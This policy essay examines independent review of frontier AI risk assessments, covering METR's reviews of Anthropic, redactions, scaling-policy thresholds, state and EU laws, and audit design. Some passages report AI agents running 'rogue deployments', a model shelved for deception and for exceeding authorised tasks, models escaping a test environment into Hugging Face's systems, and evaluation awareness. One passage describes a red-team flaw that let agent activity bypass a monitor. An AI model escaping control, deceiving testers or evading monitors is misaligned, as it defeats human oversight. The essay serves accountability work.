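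METR's next project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was broader. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

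The table compares five of METR's reviews, including two from later in 2026.

| Review | What METR could examine | Company's control over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers to questions, one interview | Checked the text for confidential information | Nothing |
| April 2026, automated research | Private supplement, answers to questions | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
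| May 2026, four companies | Best internal models, private information | Could redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not approve the report | Some supporting details |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the risk report only | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| November 2026, automated research | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

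Anthropic does not seem to have used its veto, but published reviews are a poor guide to how often companies suppress them, because a vetoed review never appears. In the April case, METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never come out. The silent exit in the May project gave less protection, because a company could have left after METR found something embarrassing and readers would not have known that it had taken part.

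Anthropic removed the most material once METR had the best access. This is understandable, since METR had by then seen much more that competitors would like to know. But readers of the November assessment cannot check the evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the main points.

### How independent METR is

METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their models. So unlike Gujarat's factories, the companies do not pay their reviewer, but each company still decides whether METR can examine it. Anthropic arranged for METR to review its risk reports. METR organised the four-company project itself, but could include only companies that agreed to join.

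METR acknowledged that it depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and its later decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful reviewer might leave out such claims anyway. But the omissions all favour the companies, and a series of small, reasonable decisions like these can add up to a bias.

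Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for financial auditors. The evidence that METR's conclusions are biased is weaker. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in all three reviews up to April 2026, but this could be because it was lenient or because the models really were safe.

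Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. METR lacks the legal powers of bank supervisors and has only what Anthropic grants it. Even with those powers, German supervisors missed a large bias.

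Anthropic began providing this access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. By then it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

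Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that more access may not be enough if nobody knows how to measure the risk. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled method for testing whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

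### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. The company also said that AI had made its own research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic was willing to publish a higher estimate than before, which suggests that its reports do not always reassure. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer.

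Whether anyone had to review the August report depended on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. These require an outside review only if two conditions hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions.

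The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee Anthropic, can also ask for a review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted with disapproval that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic nevertheless arranged for METR to review parts of that report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review relatively lightweight, since they had only the internal version of the report to work from.

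METR had much better access for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A model crosses the policy's threshold for automated research if it replaces the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress has become twice as fast and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Suppose that a year of better algorithms and more computing power normally has the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

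*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It found that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change. Cotra interpreted the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

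A threshold of two falls in the middle of that range, so measurement alone cannot settle whether it has been crossed, and the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic. The euro area's deficit rules and the German bank rules had the same weakness. Anthropic has less to gain from a low number than the banks did, because crossing the threshold would not force it to stop work. Crossing it would make an outside review compulsory if the report was heavily redacted, and would call for stronger safeguards under recommendations that the company does not promise to follow unilaterally.

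Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Mowshowitz supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full material.

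### Changing the thresholds

Anthropic has also changed its danger threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop them. In the July 2026 policy, it covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said in the August report that its models might give significant help to relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold.

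The new wording is more specific, which may make it easier to apply. But the company adopted it when it could no longer rule out that its models met the earlier description. This resembles the Pentagon's practice of raising a weapon's cost baseline before the programme breached the old one. As a result, "below the threshold" now means something different from what it meant in February.

Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy ultimately depends on trust because the company can change the rules at any time. Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no outsider can block them.

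### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release the model. The board and the Trust receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only when Anthropic's case rests largely on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway. Anthropic chooses outside reviewers with the Trust's approval. These reviewers may criticise the company publicly but cannot stop a release.

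The policy no longer commits Anthropic to keep its risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors do. The company says that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead and no strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic also decides whether its lead is clear and its argument strong enough.

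OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has shown that a developer can withhold its own model without a regulator ordering it to. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

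The British government and the Pentagon found it much harder to refuse High Speed 2 and the Sentinel missile. OpenAI also lost less by refusing its earlier model. A railway has no substitute waiting, but OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it lost weeks of work rather than years. One refusal also cannot show how often the company approves models that an independent gatekeeper would reject. The case is good evidence that internal gates can work when the tests give a clear warning and a replacement is close, but weaker evidence of what a company would do if its only competitive model failed.

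### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days. When they release a new advanced model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that none were, and a developer that wants an outside reviewer chooses its own.

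SB 53 also makes developers liable for misleading risk estimates. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, so the rule covers deliberate distortion but not honest optimism. The penalty is also small for the developers subject to the law's main duties, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, because $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more, because employees are most likely to know when a published estimate differs from what the company believes. In the Clem7 toll-road case, such doubts came to light only through a lawsuit.

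New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that developers above the same revenue level will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers, which could give the state some expertise. But developers will still assess their own models, and a poor assessment will not prevent a release.

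Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The developers it covers will then no longer be able to decline outside review.

Compulsory audits can still be dishonest, however, as happened in Gujarat. If AI developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a similar reason to please them. It also matters what auditors check. An auditor can fairly easily establish whether a company followed its own framework, but a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still underestimate the danger. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside check about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures,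 not whether its conclusions were right.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories agree to test these models themselves, have qualified independent evaluators test them too, and report the results to the EU's AI Office.

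The developer appoints the evaluators. The code lets it do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. The first exception depends partly on the developer's own view of how dangerous its model is. The second is reasonable while few organisations can do the work, but developers could come to use it routinely if they offer terms that good evaluators will not accept.

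A bad finding can have more serious consequences in Europe than under the Californian or New York laws. From August 2026, the act lets the European Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require the developer to reduce the risk, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of these rules, the act comes closest to creating an outside gatekeeper, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission would therefore usually be acting against a product that people already use, and the American experience with credit rating agencies suggests that regulators back down when a market cannot do without the firms they are trying to punish.

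### The bill that Anthropic circulated

The US Congress has been considering national rules, and on 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

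The burden of proof is probably a more serious weakness than the lack of a licence, since certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. A German bank had to satisfy its supervisor before it could use a risk model, but under this bill the government would have to prove the danger, mostly from information the developer holds. It would also have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, which is hard when even worried experts express the risk as a probability over several years.

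The leaked bill also falls short of what Anthropic recommends elsewhere. Anthropic's own policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. A developer with a weak argument would then have to improve it, whereas under the bill it could release the model unless the government won in court.

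## Designing third-party review of AI risk assessments

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Their leaders signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company agreed to work with an "independent external auditor" and to have a board committee read the auditor's reports. The accord seems to let each company pick its own auditor and negotiate the terms, as Gujarat's factories could before the reform.

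### Recent proposals

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits. According to Fortune (2026), it aims to stop AI companies from evaluating themselves. According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit, which differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking.

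| Level | Length | What the auditor could detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Careless safety work, cherry-picked test results | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Continuous | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
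| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all developers near the frontier and level 2 soon for the leading developers, and consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first level 1 audits, so one of the best AI reviews to date still relied heavily on the company's word.

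Another non-profit, Fathom, promotes independent verification organisations. In its 2025 version, a government sets safety goals, authorised private verifiers work out how to test for them, and AI companies volunteer for certification. Virginia ordered a study of such a system in April 2026 (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill for a voluntary pilot.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large AI developers to undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill would bar states from adding their own rules on these matters. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into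 law, where they would soon be out of date.

But the bill's test of adequacy is weak. Under it, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass by exaggerating the benefits without changing its risk estimate. The forecasts for English roads suggest that benefit estimates can stay inflated after cost estimates improve.

### Who appoints the reviewer

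The case evidence is strongest on who appoints the reviewers. In the laboratory experiment on social audits, being paid by the audited party did not by itself make auditors lenient, so a public body could assign reviewers to AI developers even if the developers still pay for the reviews.

Random assignment needs a pool of auditors who can all do the job. Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and if this work were randomly assigned to a software specialist, the report would be honest but useless. Norway's arrangement, in which the finance ministry chooses a few qualified consortia in advance, may suit AI better. An AI regulator could keep separate lists of qualified auditors for biology, security and misalignment, and choose from the relevant list.

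The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their verifier. Licensing should exclude the worst verifiers, but developers could still pick the most lenient one that is licensed. Fathom favours competition between verifiers, but concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market fits voluntary certification more naturally than compulsory review of catastrophic risks.

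### Who pays

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer, including insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence about how well each works, but they want to see progress on this by the end of 2026.

They consider insurers promising because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But it loses money only on the harm it covers. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $500 billion.

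A levy avoids this problem. Suppose six developers each pay $3 million a year into a fund that a regulator controls. The $18 million would pay for up to 18 level 2 audits, and no developer could withhold money from a reviewer it disliked. But whoever controls the fund also controls the amount of scrutiny, so a government that wanted less could cut the budget.

### When shading a report pays

A reviewer who cares only about money gains from shading a report when

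V > p × L

where V is the value of keeping the client, p is the chance that someone detects the shading, and L is what the reviewer then loses. Suppose an honest report would cost the reviewer a client worth $3 million in future profit. Detection would cost $20 million in lost licences and other work, but the chance of it is only 5 per cent. The expected loss is $1 million, so shading pays.

If a second team repeats one review in five and recognises shading four times out of five, the chance of detection rises to about 20 per cent and the expected loss to $4 million. Alternatively, a regulator could assign and pay the reviewer. The reviewer would then look to the client only for possible consulting work or a later job, worth perhaps $0.5 million.

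| Arrangement | Value of pleasing the client | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $3 million | 5% | $1 million | Yes |
| Client chooses and pays, with back-checks | $3 million | 20% | $4 million | No |
| Central assignment and payment | $0.5 million | 5% | $1 million | No |
| Central assignment and payment, with back-checks | $0.5 million | 20% | $4 million | No |

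The table omits what a reviewer can save by skipping work, which makes central payment look sufficient on its own. If skipping most of the work saves $1 million, the total gain under central payment is $1.5 million, more than the expected loss of $1 million. With back-checks alone, the gain and the expected loss are both $4 million, so the reviewer has no financial reason to be honest. Only combining the two makes the expected loss comfortably larger than the gain. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar temptation, since inventing readings was cheaper than taking samples.

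For METR, which takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, V is mostly the value of continued access to the companies' models and staff. Central payment would not change that, but a legal right of access would. L may also be smaller than it looks, because a regulator will hesitate to ban an organisation if only three can do the work, just as American regulators gave way to the rating agencies.

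### Access to models, staff and unpublished data

Reviewers need information that the developer did not select. The Pentagon's estimators had such information for the Sentinel missile because they used Navy data.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reviewers work inside the company with the same access as employees who assess similar risks. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and exposed a flaw that let an agent's activity bypass the monitor if someone changed a single setting. METR thought that a person without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would probably not have noticed the flaw.

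Reviewers had less access in a later investigation at OpenAI, whose models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

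Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant any further request unless they can give a specific reason for refusing. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, a developer would risk little by withholding an embarrassing document that could do it serious harm.

Some visits should also be unannounced. Gujarat's factories could turn on their filters for an audit, and a developer could tidy its records or brief its staff before a scheduled visit. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, calls this problem evaluation awareness. Records of ordinary use are harder to stage than a scheduled test. But surprise visits are expensive to arrange, and staff who know that reviewers can read their messages may move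 sensitive conversations elsewhere.

### Whether the reviewer estimates first

A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may notice its errors but miss what it leaves out. The reviewer may also absorb its bias, as international organisations seem to have done with European governments' budget forecasts.

The reviewer could receive the data, the models and access to staff, but not the developer's conclusion. Both sides would then record a probability or a range with a third party before comparing their estimates. If the developer estimates a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the next year and the reviewer estimates 1 per cent, everyone can see a tenfold disagreement that would have been hidden if both had written "very low".

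The evidence for this procedure is indirect. Norway's consultants make their own estimates, but they see the agency's figures first, and no case compared reviewers who had seen the original estimate with reviewers who had not. The procedure would also cost more than commenting on a finished report, and the reviewer might waste time rediscovering things the developer could have explained.

A cheaper option is to fix the rules of a test before anyone knows the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as many scientists do. A registered plan for Anthropic's survey of 16 employees would have specified the answer options, whom the company could contact again and how to count missing replies. METR might then have objected to the 50 per cent option before anyone answered.

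### What the reviewer may publish

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some findings private, such as a weakness that hackers could exploit. They also have reasons to hide findings that are merely embarrassing, and outsiders who see only a blacked-out page can't tell which kind of finding was removed.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but the reviewer would control the text and state whether the removals affected the conclusions. This is stricter than the OpenAI investigation, which let the company remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, with arbitration if the developer and reviewer disagree about what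 to publish.

Allowing developers to withdraw from a review before publication is more harmful than allowing them to redact it. Suppose reviewers complete ten assessments, three of them unfavourable, and developers suppress two of the three. The public sees eight assessments, only one of them unfavourable, and will think problems are much rarer than they are. If developers insist on a right to withdraw, every review should at least appear on a public list when it begins, so that readers can count those that were never published.

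Publication may also expose a developer to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues cite an American court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies that fear this will share less with reviewers. Yet keeping all such documents from the courts would remove one of the few ways to expose concealed doubts like those in the Clem7 case.

### Who acts on the findings

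Accurate audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was likely to step in. This suggests that the effect of an AI review may depend on who receives it. Reviewers could report to a company's safety chief, its board or a government. Charnock and colleagues note that a safety chief may have reasons to play down bad news or may lack the authority to act on it. They propose referring serious unresolved problems to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if the company still fails to deal with them. Under the White House accord, problems go no higher than the board, whose members have a duty to the company and usually want its products to succeed.

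The FRONTIER Act would go much further in an emergency. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic's leaked bill would instead require the government to win in court before imposing a suspension.

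Most unfavourable findings will concern problems much less serious than an imminent catastrophe. For example, a verifier may conclude that a monitoring system misses too much, or that the evidence doesn't support a claim of very low risk. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix such problems earlier. One rule could bar a developer from releasing a more capable model until it has answered the reviewer's serious objections. Another could base the required safeguards on the reviewer's risk estimate instead of the developer's. Either rule would delay the release of some safe models, but the second would avoid the weakness of the German bank rules.

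A government that has the power to stop a project may also be reluctant to use it, as Britain's was with High Speed 2. An administration that sees AI as a race with China may be slow to suspend a leading American model.

### Who checks the reviewer

Certification, which shows that a reviewer can do the work, did not prevent false reports in Gujarat. A back-check shows whether the reviewer actually did the work.

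Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. It could also have another auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If each audit costs $1 million and the body repeats one in five, checking adds an average of $200,000 per audit. Two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about a judgement, so repeating an audit is most informative for facts such as test scores, survey counts and whether a monitor was switched on.

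The FRONTIER Act relies more on licences. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had not carried out. This gives verifiers a reason to look hard for problems, but it also rewards them for listing every problem they can think of, since the bill sets no similar penalty for false alarms. Rating agencies became more cautious under one-sided liability, and verifiers might too. However, a careless verifier could keep its licence for years if no disaster happens.

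### What reviewers can score

Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check the final estimate in an AI risk report against outcomes, and the worst might leave nobody able to learn from them.

But a risk estimate rests on many smaller claims that reviewers can check within days or months:

- **Test results.** Before a new model takes a test, the developer and the reviewer each predict its score.
- **Capability dates.** They give the probability that a model will be able to do a specified task by a certain date, such as running a research project without help.
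- **Incidents.** They predict how often agents will exceed their permissions in the next quarter, or how many staged attacks the monitors will miss.
- **Survey facts.** They predict what share of staff will give a certain answer when an outsider asks, and the outsider then runs the survey.

Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether current methods for keeping models under control will still work in three, six and twelve months. A reviewer can score the answers as forecasts if the staff give probabilities and someone defines in advance what would count as failure.

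Suppose a developer gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 30 unwelcome events, such as an outside team defeating a particular safeguard within a week. These estimates imply that about three will happen, but nine do. If the events were independent and the estimates correct, the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 500. The developer is almost certainly too optimistic about something, and reviewers can discover this without waiting for a disaster. The events may not be independent, because one weak monitor could explain several of them. Reviewers should therefore choose events that test different safeguards.

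Smaller errors can also carry through to the final estimate. A developer might put the yearly chance that a model attempts serious sabotage at 1 in 100, the chance that monitors miss it at 1 in 50, and the chance that a missed attempt causes a catastrophe at 1 in 20. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. If reviewers stage attacks and find that the monitors miss 1 in 5, the estimate rises to 1 in 10,000. The chance that a missed attempt causes a catastrophe remains a guess, and a model determined to cause harm might evade monitors more often than the staged attacks did.

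Developers can manipulate these scores too, by including many easy questions if they choose the questions, or by searching less carefully for incidents so that they record fewer. Anthropic initially failed to notice some incidents in its own security testing, according to Charnock and colleagues. Reviewers should therefore choose most of the questions themselves and rely on incidents they have staged, because they know how many there were. Even then, a good record on short-term predictions is only moderate evidence of good judgement about unprecedented events. A bad record is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a developer on harder questions if it cannot predict its own test results.

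### Objections

There may be too few people to do all this. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full time to evaluate frontier AI. They propose training academics and letting specialists subcontract to larger audit firms. However, few companies need the deepest scrutiny. Teams of ten at each of the six companies that accepted the December deadline would require 60 people, which is feasible but would take many of them away from other work. Random assignment, rotation and bans on later jobs in the industry would make the shortage worse, so a regulator may have to introduce them gradually.

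Developers also worry that reviewers will leak valuable secrets. Banks and nuclear plants already host resident inspectors, and a company can require reviewers to use its own laptops and leave their notes on site. Charnock and colleagues point out that a contract can make reviewers wait before joining a competitor, while employees may be able to do so immediately. These safeguards address most of the worry about ordinary trade secrets. They are less convincing for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a single theft could do lasting damage, but few reviews would need copies of the weights.

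The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Having reviewers continuously present would help, as would conclusions that expire when the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Neither helps if nobody knows how to measure the danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses that it is difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. In such cases a reviewer can still report that the evidence is inadequate, as METR did, but can't produce a good estimate.

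Reviewers who spend years inside a company become well informed but may also come to see things its way, so the case for checking their findings is stronger than it is for reviewers who visit occasionally. Charnock et al. suggest periodic checks by the reviewers' colleagues who work elsewhere. Rotating reviewers might also help, though the evidence from auditing is discouraging when the client still picks the replacement.

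Reviewers could instead become too cautious and hold up useful models. The scores for smaller predictions offer some protection, because they penalise overestimates as well as underestimates. It would also help to separate the estimate from the safety margin, because if reviewers add their own margins without saying so, nobody can tell how cautious the decision is. Apollo Research notes that the European code already requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A reviewer could give a best estimate and the regulator could openly decide how much to add, much as a transport ministry can choose between a P50 and a P80 budget.

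The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system might protect AI companies more than the public. Fathom's voluntary model offers certified companies more legal clarity, which could become protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues think that broad legal protection in exchange for a shallow audit would be worse than nothing for almost everyone. A court could instead treat an audit as evidence that a company took care, and still hear evidence that the audit was poor or that the company ignored it.
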